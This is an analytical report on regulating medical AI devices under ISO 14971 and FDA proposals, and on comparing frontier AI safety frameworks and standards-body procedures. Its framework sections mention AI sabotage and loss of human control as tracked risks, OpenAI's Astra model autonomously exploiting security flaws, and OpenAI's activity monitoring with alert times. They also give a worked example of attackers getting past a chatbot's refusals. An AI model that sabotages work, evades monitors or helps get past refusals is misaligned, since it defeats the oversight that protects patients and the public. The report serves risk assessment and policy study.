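The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, considers this the most important idea in the paper and proposed much the same thing to the agency's outside advisers in November 2024. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything.

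Suppose the drafter's manufacturer releases it after 300 clean tests instead of 4,500 and then reviews 1% of live summaries. If the true rate of critical omissions is 1%, the highest rate that 300 clean tests don't rule out, the drafter harms 15 patients a year. Reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one critical omission in their first 300 live summaries, but at a 1% sampling rate they need about three and a half months to review that many. By then the drafter has probably harmed four or five patients.

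The manufacturer could do much better by reviewing all of the first 4,500 live summaries. That would take 16 days, during which fewer than one patient would be harmed on average. But shadow deployment, where nobody uses the drafts, would provide the same evidence about the model with the same 1,125 hours of review and no risk to anyone. For measuring how often the model makes mistakes, the trade therefore gains very little except earlier revenue, while patients bear the risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be reliable enough to support an application, and a clear answer would remove much of the reason for the trade.

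The case for monitoring is stronger for things that nobody can measure before release. Monitoring is the only realistic way to learn whether doctors still read the drafts carefully after a year of finding them reliable, or how well the drafter performs in hospitals that didn't take part in the tests.

Monitoring can replace evidence only if bad results lead to action. As the sampling figures show, the results will often be ambiguous, and a manufacturer that depends on the product's revenue has an incentive to dismiss two errors, where one was expected, as bad luck. The manufacturer and the FDA would therefore need to agree before release on how many errors would force the manufacturer to restrict or withdraw the product.

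Lenz points to earlier FDA guidance on benefit-risk decisions, under which data collected after release could similarly allow the agency to authorise a device despite open questions about its effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. The new proposal goes further because it covers uncertainty about the balance of benefit and risk, which includes uncertainty about safety.

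Some hospitals appear open to a version of the trade. 24x7 Magazine reports that the American Hospital Association, responding to an earlier FDA request about monitoring, suggested that a detailed monitoring plan could streamline a device's clearance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose and welcomed the FDA's focus on them. But support for more monitoring isn't necessarily support for less testing before release.

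### The TEMPO pilot

The TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot already puts the trade into practice by exempting its participants from premarket authorisation. According to Innolitics, Limbic's phone therapy agent was available by late August 2026 to people with depression on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

Despite the exemption, Limbic has published a study in *Nature Medicine*, which Innolitics treats as an early example of the evidence the FDA may come to expect from such products.

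Depression suits this kind of pilot in one respect, because the company can track improvement with a short questionnaire that patients fill in every few weeks. The worst harm is much harder to measure. If 2,000 people used the product and none came to serious harm because of it, the true rate could still be about one in 670. The pilot would also need people outside the company to look into any suicide attempt, since a phone agent's records can show what it said to a patient but not what the patient did afterwards. TEMPO can therefore produce good evidence about typical benefit but only weak evidence about rare, severe harm, which matters most for the acceptance decision.

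### Who should answer for failures

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, health care providers and medical technology firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Provider groups want developers to carry the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants requirements to rise with risk, though the two groups may disagree about how much a given risk should require.

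*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) described a split, similar to those in earlier rounds, after the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued that the agency already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted the approval pathways updated. RAPS reported that the FDA's advisers were also divided on whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable.

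In 2025 the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use and received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after release, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and companies preferred the existing rules to new ones. The American Hospital Association asked for monitoring standards for vendors, scaled to risk, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The Consumer Technology Association acknowledged that there are "few established protocols" for deciding who should monitor generative AI once it is in use, but warned the FDA against burdensome mandates.

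The doctors' argument from the risk file is stronger than their argument about evaluation. The drafter's manufacturer counts the doctor's signature as a control and assumes that doctors miss 30% of critical omissions. It therefore expected these misses and accepted the resulting risk of harm when it released the product. It can't fairly use the doctor's review to lower its risk estimate and then blame the doctor for each missed omission.

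The manufacturer's responsibility has limits, though. Suppose a hospital gives each doctor 30 drafts to sign at the end of a shift, and the share of omissions they miss rises to 60%. The drafter now harms 30 patients a year instead of 15 because of the hospital's working arrangements. Hurried signing is foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer still has to analyse it and could design the software to prevent signing in bulk. A hospital that insisted on switching off that safeguard would have a much weaker claim against the manufacturer.

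DHInsights finds it unclear how the FDA's median-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm. Patients sometimes successfully sue doctors of average skill for their mistakes. A product that only has to match such a doctor will make similar mistakes, and FDA authorisation may not settle who pays for them.

Placing all the responsibility on developers is hard in practice because they lack some of the information they need. The drafter's manufacturer knows how the model works, but the hospital has the patient records and the doctors' corrections, and knows what happened to the patient. The manufacturer needs all of this to carry out its clause 10 duties. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for products that continue to work well, but that in practice "that's not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. A workable contract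 for the drafter would have the hospital supply a regular sample of signed summaries with the matching records, and have the manufacturer review them and pay for the work.

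## Using the same method for general-purpose models

The drafter's manufacturer knows which hospitals use its product and can ask them for records. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't, and its model may power the drafter and thousands of other products. Such a model has no single task or defined group of patients, so anyone applying the ISO 14971 procedure to it has to first decide whose risk they are managing.

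### Whose risk

ISO uses the word "risk" in two ways. In ISO 14971, it concerns harm to people, property or the environment. In ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, it means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000 and keeps its definition.

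The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. In the earlier example, where a lung scan is missing from the drafter's summary, the patient's late cancer diagnosis is a serious harm under ISO 14971. Under ISO 31000, the company could rate the risk as low because hardly anyone will trace the diagnosis back to the summary. It could also insure itself, which ISO 31000 accepts as a way of treating risk, even though the patient would be as likely to be hurt as before.

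Even if a company makes patient safety one of its objectives, as a responsible one would, the protection depends on that choice. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer chooses how much harm is acceptable but must always take harm into account. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that ISO/IEC 23894 and related frameworks tend to defer to the priorities of model providers.

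A law that protects the public needs the product-safety definition of risk, which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act uses this definition.

### The European draft standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a risk management standard, prEN 18228, to support the AI Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is explicitly based on product safety, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears only in an annex that imposes no requirements.

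The contents page follows ISO 14971 almost step by step, from the policy and plan to the collection of information after release. As in ISO 14971, the provider must set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The definition of the risk management file also comes from the device standard.

The changes mostly widen the analysis:

- The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An unfair refusal of a loan has no obvious place on a scale that runs from discomfort to death, so an annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with rights.
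- Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate, and it includes interactions with other AI systems.
- Testing has a clause of its own, which covers tests in real-world conditions.
- The intended purpose includes what the provider says in its advertising and sales material. If a chatbot company's advertisement shows someone asking about a blood test, the company can't easily claim that its product has no medical purpose.

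One change narrows the definition of harm. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights, while ISO 14971 counts it as harm in itself.

The drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's record for *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026) lists a 12-week ballot starting on 7 May 2026. Germany's enquiry, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran from 11 September to 11 November. The text can still change. Following it will give a company a legal presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

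The draft helps with a hiring tool or an exam marker because each has an intended purpose to analyse. It fits the underlying general-purpose model less well, and the AI Act has separate rules for such models.

### Four frameworks for general-purpose models

The main guide to those rules is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

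All three companies also have their own frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025). These frameworks cover only the most severe harms, so they don't cover a wrong drug dose for one patient.

| Step in ISO 14971 | Code of Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
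|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Four capability thresholds | Three categories of capability | Critical capability levels in several areas |
| Estimate the risk | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | Thresholds, then a judgment of the remaining risk | Two thresholds, High and Critical | Early-warning tests for each level |
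| Verify the controls | Tests of safeguards, some by outsiders | A published argument about the safeguards | An internal advisory group's review | A safety case |
| Accept what remains | Risk tiers set in advance, with a safety margin | Chief executive and a scaling officer weigh risks against benefits | Management decides after the group's advice | Company review of the safety case |

### Naming the risks

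A device team starts with what the product is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do that. Under these frameworks, developers instead start with a few possible disasters and assess whether the model could contribute to them. The Code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also look for others.

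The companies' lists differ from the Code's and from each other. Anthropic's thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI deals with persuasion separately, through usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation. Anthropic described the scope of its first Risk Report under version 3 as "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

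ISO 14971 requires a more thorough search than choosing the most prominent dangers, though that choice is sensible when time is short. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the companies' frameworks for narrow threat models that overlook interactions between capabilities or between AI systems. STPA, the control-based method described earlier, revealed gaps in such frameworks that a list of disasters would miss.

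The paper also distinguishes harms of incompetence, such as the drafter's missing anticoagulant, from harms of competence, such as help with designing a virus. Such help becomes more likely as the model improves. ISO 14971 already covers harm from a device that works as designed, but a team that tests only for mistakes would give a high score to a model that can help design a virus.

### Thresholds in place of probabilities

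In ISO terms, a model's dangerous capability is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when the model helps someone who wants to use that capability, and harm is the resulting injury or damage. A capability threshold is therefore based on the hazard and leaves out the probability of a hazardous situation or harm.

Capability thresholds are used because there is too little data to estimate how likely a catastrophic harm is. The ISO fallback is to judge risk by severity alone, which would rank every catastrophic risk at the top, whatever the model could do. A threshold at least separates models that can help build a weapon from models that can't.

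OpenAI classifies a capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Models with High capabilities need safeguards before release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, models with Critical capabilities also need them during development.

Even numerical thresholds depend on judgment. Anthropic will treat its research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would mean about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Someone still has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI.

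In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold. However, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may not have tried the right approach. The drafter's team could put an upper bound on its error rate by sampling hospital records, but nobody can draw a random sample of all the ways to get help from a model.

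In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It sensibly tightened its controls without waiting for proof, which is similar to the ISO advice to set an unknown probability to 1. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

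### Putting numbers on the path to harm

Wisakanto and colleagues think developers can do better than relying on thresholds. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for spacecraft and nuclear power plants, breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each and combines them. ISO's live-wire example does this on a small scale. An AI model is harder to assess this way because it has no separate parts with known failure rates, so their version traces how the model's abilities could lead to harm in society.

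Suppose assessors want to know whether a chatbot could contribute to deaths in a hospital over the next year. A simplified version of the method, with invented numbers, would go like this:

1. **Pick one aspect of the system.** The choices are its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it can affect. The assessors pick its knowledge of computer security and ask what becomes possible if that is as strong as it could plausibly be while everything else stays the same.
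2. **Write out a path to harm.** A criminal gang gets past the chatbot's refusals and uses its help to break into a hospital network it couldn't have entered alone. The hospital loses its records for weeks, and patients die.
3. **Rate the severity.** The scale has six levels, starting at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The assessors expect between 20 and 700, which is level 2.
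4. **Estimate each link.** Testers got past the refusals in 30% of attempts, so a gang that tries ten times has a 97% chance if the attempts are independent. The assessors put the chance of a break-in at 1 in 20, and the chance that it kills at least 20 people at 1 in 100. The product is about 1 in 2,000.
5. **Record and compare.** The estimate falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The assessors write down their evidence and assumptions, discuss large disagreements and keep the highest well-argued estimate. A matrix then turns severity and likelihood into a risk level.

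Two of the three probabilities are guesses. If the chance of a break-in were 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20, the result would be about 1 in 200, one band higher. The Therac-25's fault tree also contained precise probabilities that nobody could justify.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the estimates are subjective, may not be reproducible and depend on assessors who are competent, honest and free of bad incentives. They argue that wide bands avoid false precision, and that a written chain of reasoning gives critics something to challenge. The second argument is a good one, because a reader who doubts the 1 in 20 can replace it and see how much the answer changes, which isn't possible with a bare statement that a risk is "low".

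Better evidence can replace the guesses more fully for some harms than for others. For the hospital attack, tests on simulated networks could narrow the second probability, and records of past outages would help with the third. There are no comparable records for an engineered pandemic, and nobody can run a trial of one.

The report card that summarizes the results can also understate risk, because it shows only the highest risk level among paths that involve the same group of aspects. Thirty unrelated paths with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each would together have a probability of about 1 in 67, two bands higher, but the card would still show the level for a single path. The full matrix lists every path, so a careful reader could still notice the combined risk. When the paper came out, the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing.

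The estimates are best used to compare paths and to find which link needs more testing. They are much too rough to use as a pass mark.

### Checking the safeguards

Verifying the controls is the step that transfers best. A developer can check that a filter is in the released system and then measure how often people get past it. Anthropic uses outside specialists, rewards for anyone who reports a weakness, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It also aims for its own testers to become better than the people in its reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards.

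For weapons, though, the test has to measure how often determined attackers succeed, because the average user's success rate is nearly irrelevant.

Controls on a general-purpose model may also have to work before release, whereas a drafter on a development server can't hurt a patient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the company's latest models intended for release, and keeping its largest planned run on hold, because of concerns about Astra and an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and staff are then expected to pause that activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the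 activity it watches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups the safeguards by stage, from sealed-off test environments during research to protection against misuse after release. ISO 14971 also covers the whole life of a device.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which makes the framework a weak commitment. This criticism is fair and also applies to Anthropic's "strong argument" standard. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. In the drafter's case, a limit of one harmed patient a year led to a required error rate and then to a number of tests, but the "strong argument" standard provides no way to calculate either.

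Traceability is more achievable. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover the threats, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the reasoning about the remaining risk. The company must also track and report any later departure from the safeguards it described. The public version may leave out sensitive details, but at least 200 employees see the full text. These reports are close to a risk management file, and publishing them is a useful addition.

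### Who decides, and when

Under all these frameworks, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as a device manufacturer does under ISO 14971. It matters most that the developer sets the criteria before it knows how the model performs.

The Code is the strictest on this. Signatories define risk tiers in advance, mainly by capability, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. They then send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The drafter's file would benefit from listing such conditions too. It might state, for example, that the risk estimate no longer holds if doctors miss more than 40% of omissions.

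Anthropic has moved in the other direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

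Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and that the new policy is built around flexibility. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, but the criteria were meant to bind the company even when following them is inconvenient, as it is in a competitive race.

The argument also has a flaw when everyone uses it. If five companies' models would each give an attacker the same help, each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little. If all five then keep their models available, the risk remains. The drafter's manufacturer argued similarly when it compared its product only with present practice. Anthropic partly guards against this. Its reports must acknowledge high absolute risk, and if comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, the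 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

OpenAI's framework had another gap that would make a device plan incomplete. It set a Critical threshold, but according to the 2025 commentary, the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model that reached it. When Astra approached the threshold in August 2026, OpenAI was still deciding what safeguards it needed, and it announced that it would extend the framework.

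A regulator or an authorised outside assessor also reviews the device maker's file before most higher-risk devices go on sale. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only in limited cases, mainly when the report covers a model past its research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The Code requires outside evaluators for many models, with exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find anyone qualified.

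Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but has no pass mark to apply if the framework doesn't set one.

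### What a device has and a general model lacks

ISO 14971 relies on a bounded use, which the drafter has. The developer of a general-purpose model can restrict who has access and which requests the model answers, but each restriction covers one danger and leaves the model's other uses open. Companies that build products on the model can better limit how it is used, so they should carry out much of the ordinary device procedure.

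The standard also relies on data from small, frequent harms. The drafter omits minor facts every day, and counting these omissions helps the team estimate the serious ones. Catastrophes can't be counted this way, because public chatbots of this kind have existed for about four years without causing one. By the same calculation as for the drafter's clean tests, four clean years rule out only a yearly probability above about 53%, and even that assumes that this year's models are as dangerous as those of 2022. Near misses are the best substitute, as in aviation, which is a good reason for developers to publish full accounts of incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

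The balance of benefit and risk is the hardest part to transfer. A patient who takes a risk with a device usually stands to gain from it and can discuss the choice with a doctor. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model and was not asked to accept the risk, while the gains go to users and the company.

Under its policy, Anthropic tries to weigh benefits and risks for the world as a whole, and it must explain in its reports whether the benefits justify the risks. When a decision rests partly on comparison with competitors, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. That may be a real benefit, but it grows with the company's success, so it is hard to separate from the business advantages that device manufacturers are not allowed to count. A company is poorly placed to judge this about itself,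 and the people who would bear the risk have no part in the decision.

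## How standards bodies define consensus and balance

The committee that wrote the rule letting device manufacturers judge their own residual risk also excluded LLMs from the 2026 guidance. Committee members are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time. ISO and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the U.S. member of ISO, have rules for when such a committee may publish a text on behalf of everyone the text affects.

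### Who controls what

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and they sit on its technical committees. TC 210, the committee for medical device quality management, works on ISO 14971 jointly with an IEC subcommittee. Participating members must vote on a committee's drafts, while observers may attend meetings and comment. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure and is now a single rulebook for both organisations. The new edition took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), so the machine learning guidance, published in June, came out under the previous one.

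A working group of experts, led by a convenor, writes the text. The committee appoints convenors for up to three years at a time, with no limit on reappointment. The convenor calls the meetings, may invite a guest to at most two of them, and can propose skipping the stage at which the whole committee comments on a draft. The group works by consensus, so the convenor can't impose a text, but has considerable influence over it by planning the discussions. Convenors must set aside their country's position, but the same clause doesn't mention their employer's. This omission matters when the convenor works for a manufacturer, as van Vroonhoven does.

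The secretariat is the national body that runs the committee, which for TC 210 is ANSI. The secretariat circulates drafts, sets agendas, nominates the chair, compiles comments and proposes the next step for each draft. The chair has no vote but decides when a draft is ready for ballot.

Each country has a mirror committee, a national group that follows the international work, decides the country's vote, sends comments and helps choose the country's experts. The experts act in a personal capacity, so their country can't tell them what to argue. The United Kingdom's mirror committee is a BSI subcommittee on risk analysis for medical devices. BSI supplies the list of organisations on its committees only on request, so readers can't tell from the standard whose views shaped the British position.

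### Consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition" on a substantial point from any important group with a stake. The process must also try to consider all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. ANSI similarly requires an effort to resolve every objection and substantial agreement among the interests directly affected, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity.

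Suppose a working group of ten is deciding whether manufacturers may count a doctor's review as a risk control without testing it. Nine members agree and a patient representative objects. The objection would block the text if the group required unanimity, but not if it required only a majority, which even a six-to-four vote would satisfy. Under consensus, the outcome depends on whether patients are an important part of the interests concerned and whether the objection is substantial.

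The committee's leaders, mainly the chair, decide both questions case by case. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone has expressed it at a meeting with minutes and an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. If the leaders decide it doesn't qualify, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, and the objectors can appeal. These rules prevent one stubborn member from holding up a text for years, but they also give the chair wide discretion over whose objections matter.

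When national bodies vote on the final text of an International Standard, the result depends only on vote counts, not on whether opposition is sustained. At least two thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 20 participating members vote, 14 for and 6 against, the text meets the first requirement with 70% in favour but fails the second with 30% against. If ten observer countries also vote in favour, the share against falls to 20% and the standard passes.

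Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If 20 of a committee's 30 participating members abstained, seven votes in favour and three against would be enough to approve a technical specification. A successful ballot shows that few countries objected strongly enough to vote no, but not necessarily that most agreed.

### Balance

To balance committees, ANSI sorts their members by interest. Standards developers must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. Under ANSI's customary criteria, no category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. But a developer can ask ANSI to approve a different formula, and a committee that falls out of balance must seek new members but can keep working.

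ANSI also prohibits dominance, which means using superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. The prohibition covers influence that does not show up in a count of seats. But ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

AAMI is an ANSI-accredited developer, so its American National Standards must meet these requirements. Its committees bring together manufacturers, clinicians, regulators and independent experts. The same committees often write AAMI's consensus reports and technical information reports, but these are not American National Standards, and ANSI's one-third limit does not apply to them. BSI records that AAMI's AI committee and the British subcommittee both commented on the machine learning guide that became TIR34971, but it lists only the AAMI committee as voting to approve it.

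ISO has no equivalent limit for the countries on a committee or the experts in a working group. Each country gets one vote, and ISO/IEC make national bodies responsible for taking account of "all relevant interests" at home. They encourage a national body to abstain if it lacks a national consensus or expert input. ISO encouraged secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, partly to support "more balanced international representation", meaning balance between countries.

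International associations can take part directly as liaison organisations if the participating members admit them by a two-thirds vote. They can comment and send people to working groups but cannot vote. They must be non-profit, but they can represent manufacturers as well as users. Committees should treat their comments the same way as comments from countries. However, if an international patients' group refuses to back a text, the committee should not assume that the refusal is sustained opposition.

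ISO's approach is practical because a single worldwide quota would be hard to apply to countries with very different health systems. But no one at the international level has to check whether a country's vote reflects the views of anyone except its manufacturers.

### Types of document and how long they take

A document's name indicates how much agreement its publisher needed. The table runs roughly from least to most agreement, but AAMI and ISO use different procedures, so their documents can't be ranked exactly against each other. The ISO ballot lengths and thresholds come from the 2026 Directives.

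| Document | Approval | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| AAMI consensus report | A faster process with a lower bar than AAMI's other documents | Guidance on an urgent or new topic |
| AAMI technical information report | Committee approval, with less formal review than a standard | Guidance |
| ISO technical report | Simple majority in an 8-week ballot | Information only, with no requirements or recommendations |
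| ISO technical specification | Two thirds in an 8-week ballot | Requirements or guidance on a subject still developing |
| International Standard | The two tests above, in a 12-week ballot and usually again in a 6-week ballot | Requirements |

ISO can also issue a publicly available specification to meet an urgent market need. This needs only a simple majority and expires after six years at most.

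The name "consensus report" is confusing because this type of document needs the least agreement. In Arnett (2026), an article for hospital equipment managers, Matt Williams, AAMI's vice president of standards, describes the format as rapid guidance for areas where practice changes faster than the evidence. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser, says the lower bar for agreement can leave more room for interpretation. He was discussing a newer report on the cybersecurity of machine learning devices, and he thinks that report does not make clear how to fit its advice into existing design controls.

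Labels also vary by country. The British Standard version of AAMI's machine learning guide sounds more binding than the American report, but BSI warns that it is a guide and should not be quoted "as if it were a specification".

The international version took much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2024 | ISO registers a committee draft |
| 18 October 2024 | Consultation on a committee draft begins in IEC |
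| 28 August to 20 November 2025 | First ballot |
| 26 February to 21 May 2026 | Second ballot |
| 17 June 2026 | Publication |

The first date comes from ISO (2024) and the second from the IEC listing for the project. Registration to publication took a little over 29 months. The two ballots lasted 12 weeks each, longer than the eight weeks now standard for a technical specification, but together they took less than a fifth of that time. Most of the rest went to the stages between them, such as writing, circulating drafts and answering comments.

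AAMI and BSI had already identified the need for such guidance in a 2020 white paper, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Six years later, the published text leaves out the type of model that ChatGPT made popular.

Under the new Directives, ISO and IEC will automatically cancel projects that don't reach the approval stage within 36 months. An International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. This should speed up work, but it also gives a committee a reason to drop a difficult subject instead of arguing about it. Technical changes to a specification after its ballot require another ballot, so a subject raised late is especially easy to leave out.

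### How a voluntary text gains force

None of these organisations can make law, but governments can attach legal consequences to their documents. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are also generally expected to base technical regulations on international standards.

The US FDA can recognise all or part of a standard, and it recognised only part of the 2025 biological safety standard. Declaring conformity with a recognised standard saves a manufacturer from devising and defending its own method. Doing so is optional, but Henry told Arnett that he had seen FDA reviewers copy passages from recognised standards into letters listing the faults in an application. He expects that firms will have to show they have addressed the points in the cybersecurity report, which the FDA added to its list of recognised standards in February 2026.

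The FDA has recognised at least two AAMI consensus reports, including the first machine learning guide. A document can therefore influence manufacturers much more than the level of agreement behind it would suggest. Recognition gives reviewers a useful common reference when a technology is new, but it also makes the membership of a small drafting group more important.

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for harmonised standards to support particular laws, and they often adopt an ISO text with European additions. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it comply with the law, though they can still challenge a product. The European edition of ISO 14971 already carries this presumption of conformity. ISO/TS 24971-2 can't become a harmonised standard in its present form, because EU law reserves that status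 for full European standards.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling documents. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the machine learning guidance, which is trivial for a device company but less so for a patient group that wants to check several standards.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this practice in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the commercial interests, including copyright, in the texts. The court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, so there was an overriding public interest in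 disclosure.

The ruling concerned requests to the Commission for documents it holds, so it did not oblige standards bodies to put their catalogues online. The court also left open whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. Its reasoning should extend to the European edition of ISO 14971, but not to the machine learning guidance, which does not have the same legal effect. People who can read a standard only after it is finished also cannot influence its drafting.

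### A committee that follows every rule

In an invented example, a 15-member committee is writing an American safety standard for products like the discharge-summary drafter. Five members come from manufacturers, five from hospitals, and five from patient groups and universities. No category exceeds a third, and membership is open and free. But the work takes 20 days a year, including four trips. Manufacturers treat this as part of their employees' jobs, while the hospital doctors would have to give up clinics and the patient groups can't afford the travel. After a few months, only the five manufacturer members and one doctor participate regularly, and they write the draft.

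The committee then votes. A typical ANSI rule requires a majority of the committee to vote and two thirds of those voting to approve. Eight members vote, with the five manufacturers and the doctor in favour and two patient representatives against. The standard passes with 75% approval, although two of the three voters from outside industry opposed it and seven members didn't vote. The committee must still consider the two objections and try to resolve them, but it doesn't have to accept them.

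Whether this committee breaks a rule depends largely on two terms. The first is in ANSI (2025), which requires that there be "no undue financial barriers" to participation. The committee complies if this covers only fees, but probably fails if it also covers costs such as lost earnings and travel. In its training material, ANSI (2024) recognises that cost keeps people away. It suggests, but does not require, that developers waive consumers' membership fees, pay their expenses in advance, hold meetings online and set reasonable deadlines. The second term is "dominance". The manufacturers may well dominate the drafting, but someone has to complain, and the people with the best reason to do so weren't at the meetings.

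ISO and IEC rules would reduce some barriers to participation. They forbid hosts from charging for meetings, encourage remote attendance, and require committees to respond to every comment. These rules lower the cost of attending but not the cost of participants' working time. The definition of sustained opposition is a particular obstacle for absent groups, because someone has to voice the objection at a minuted meeting.

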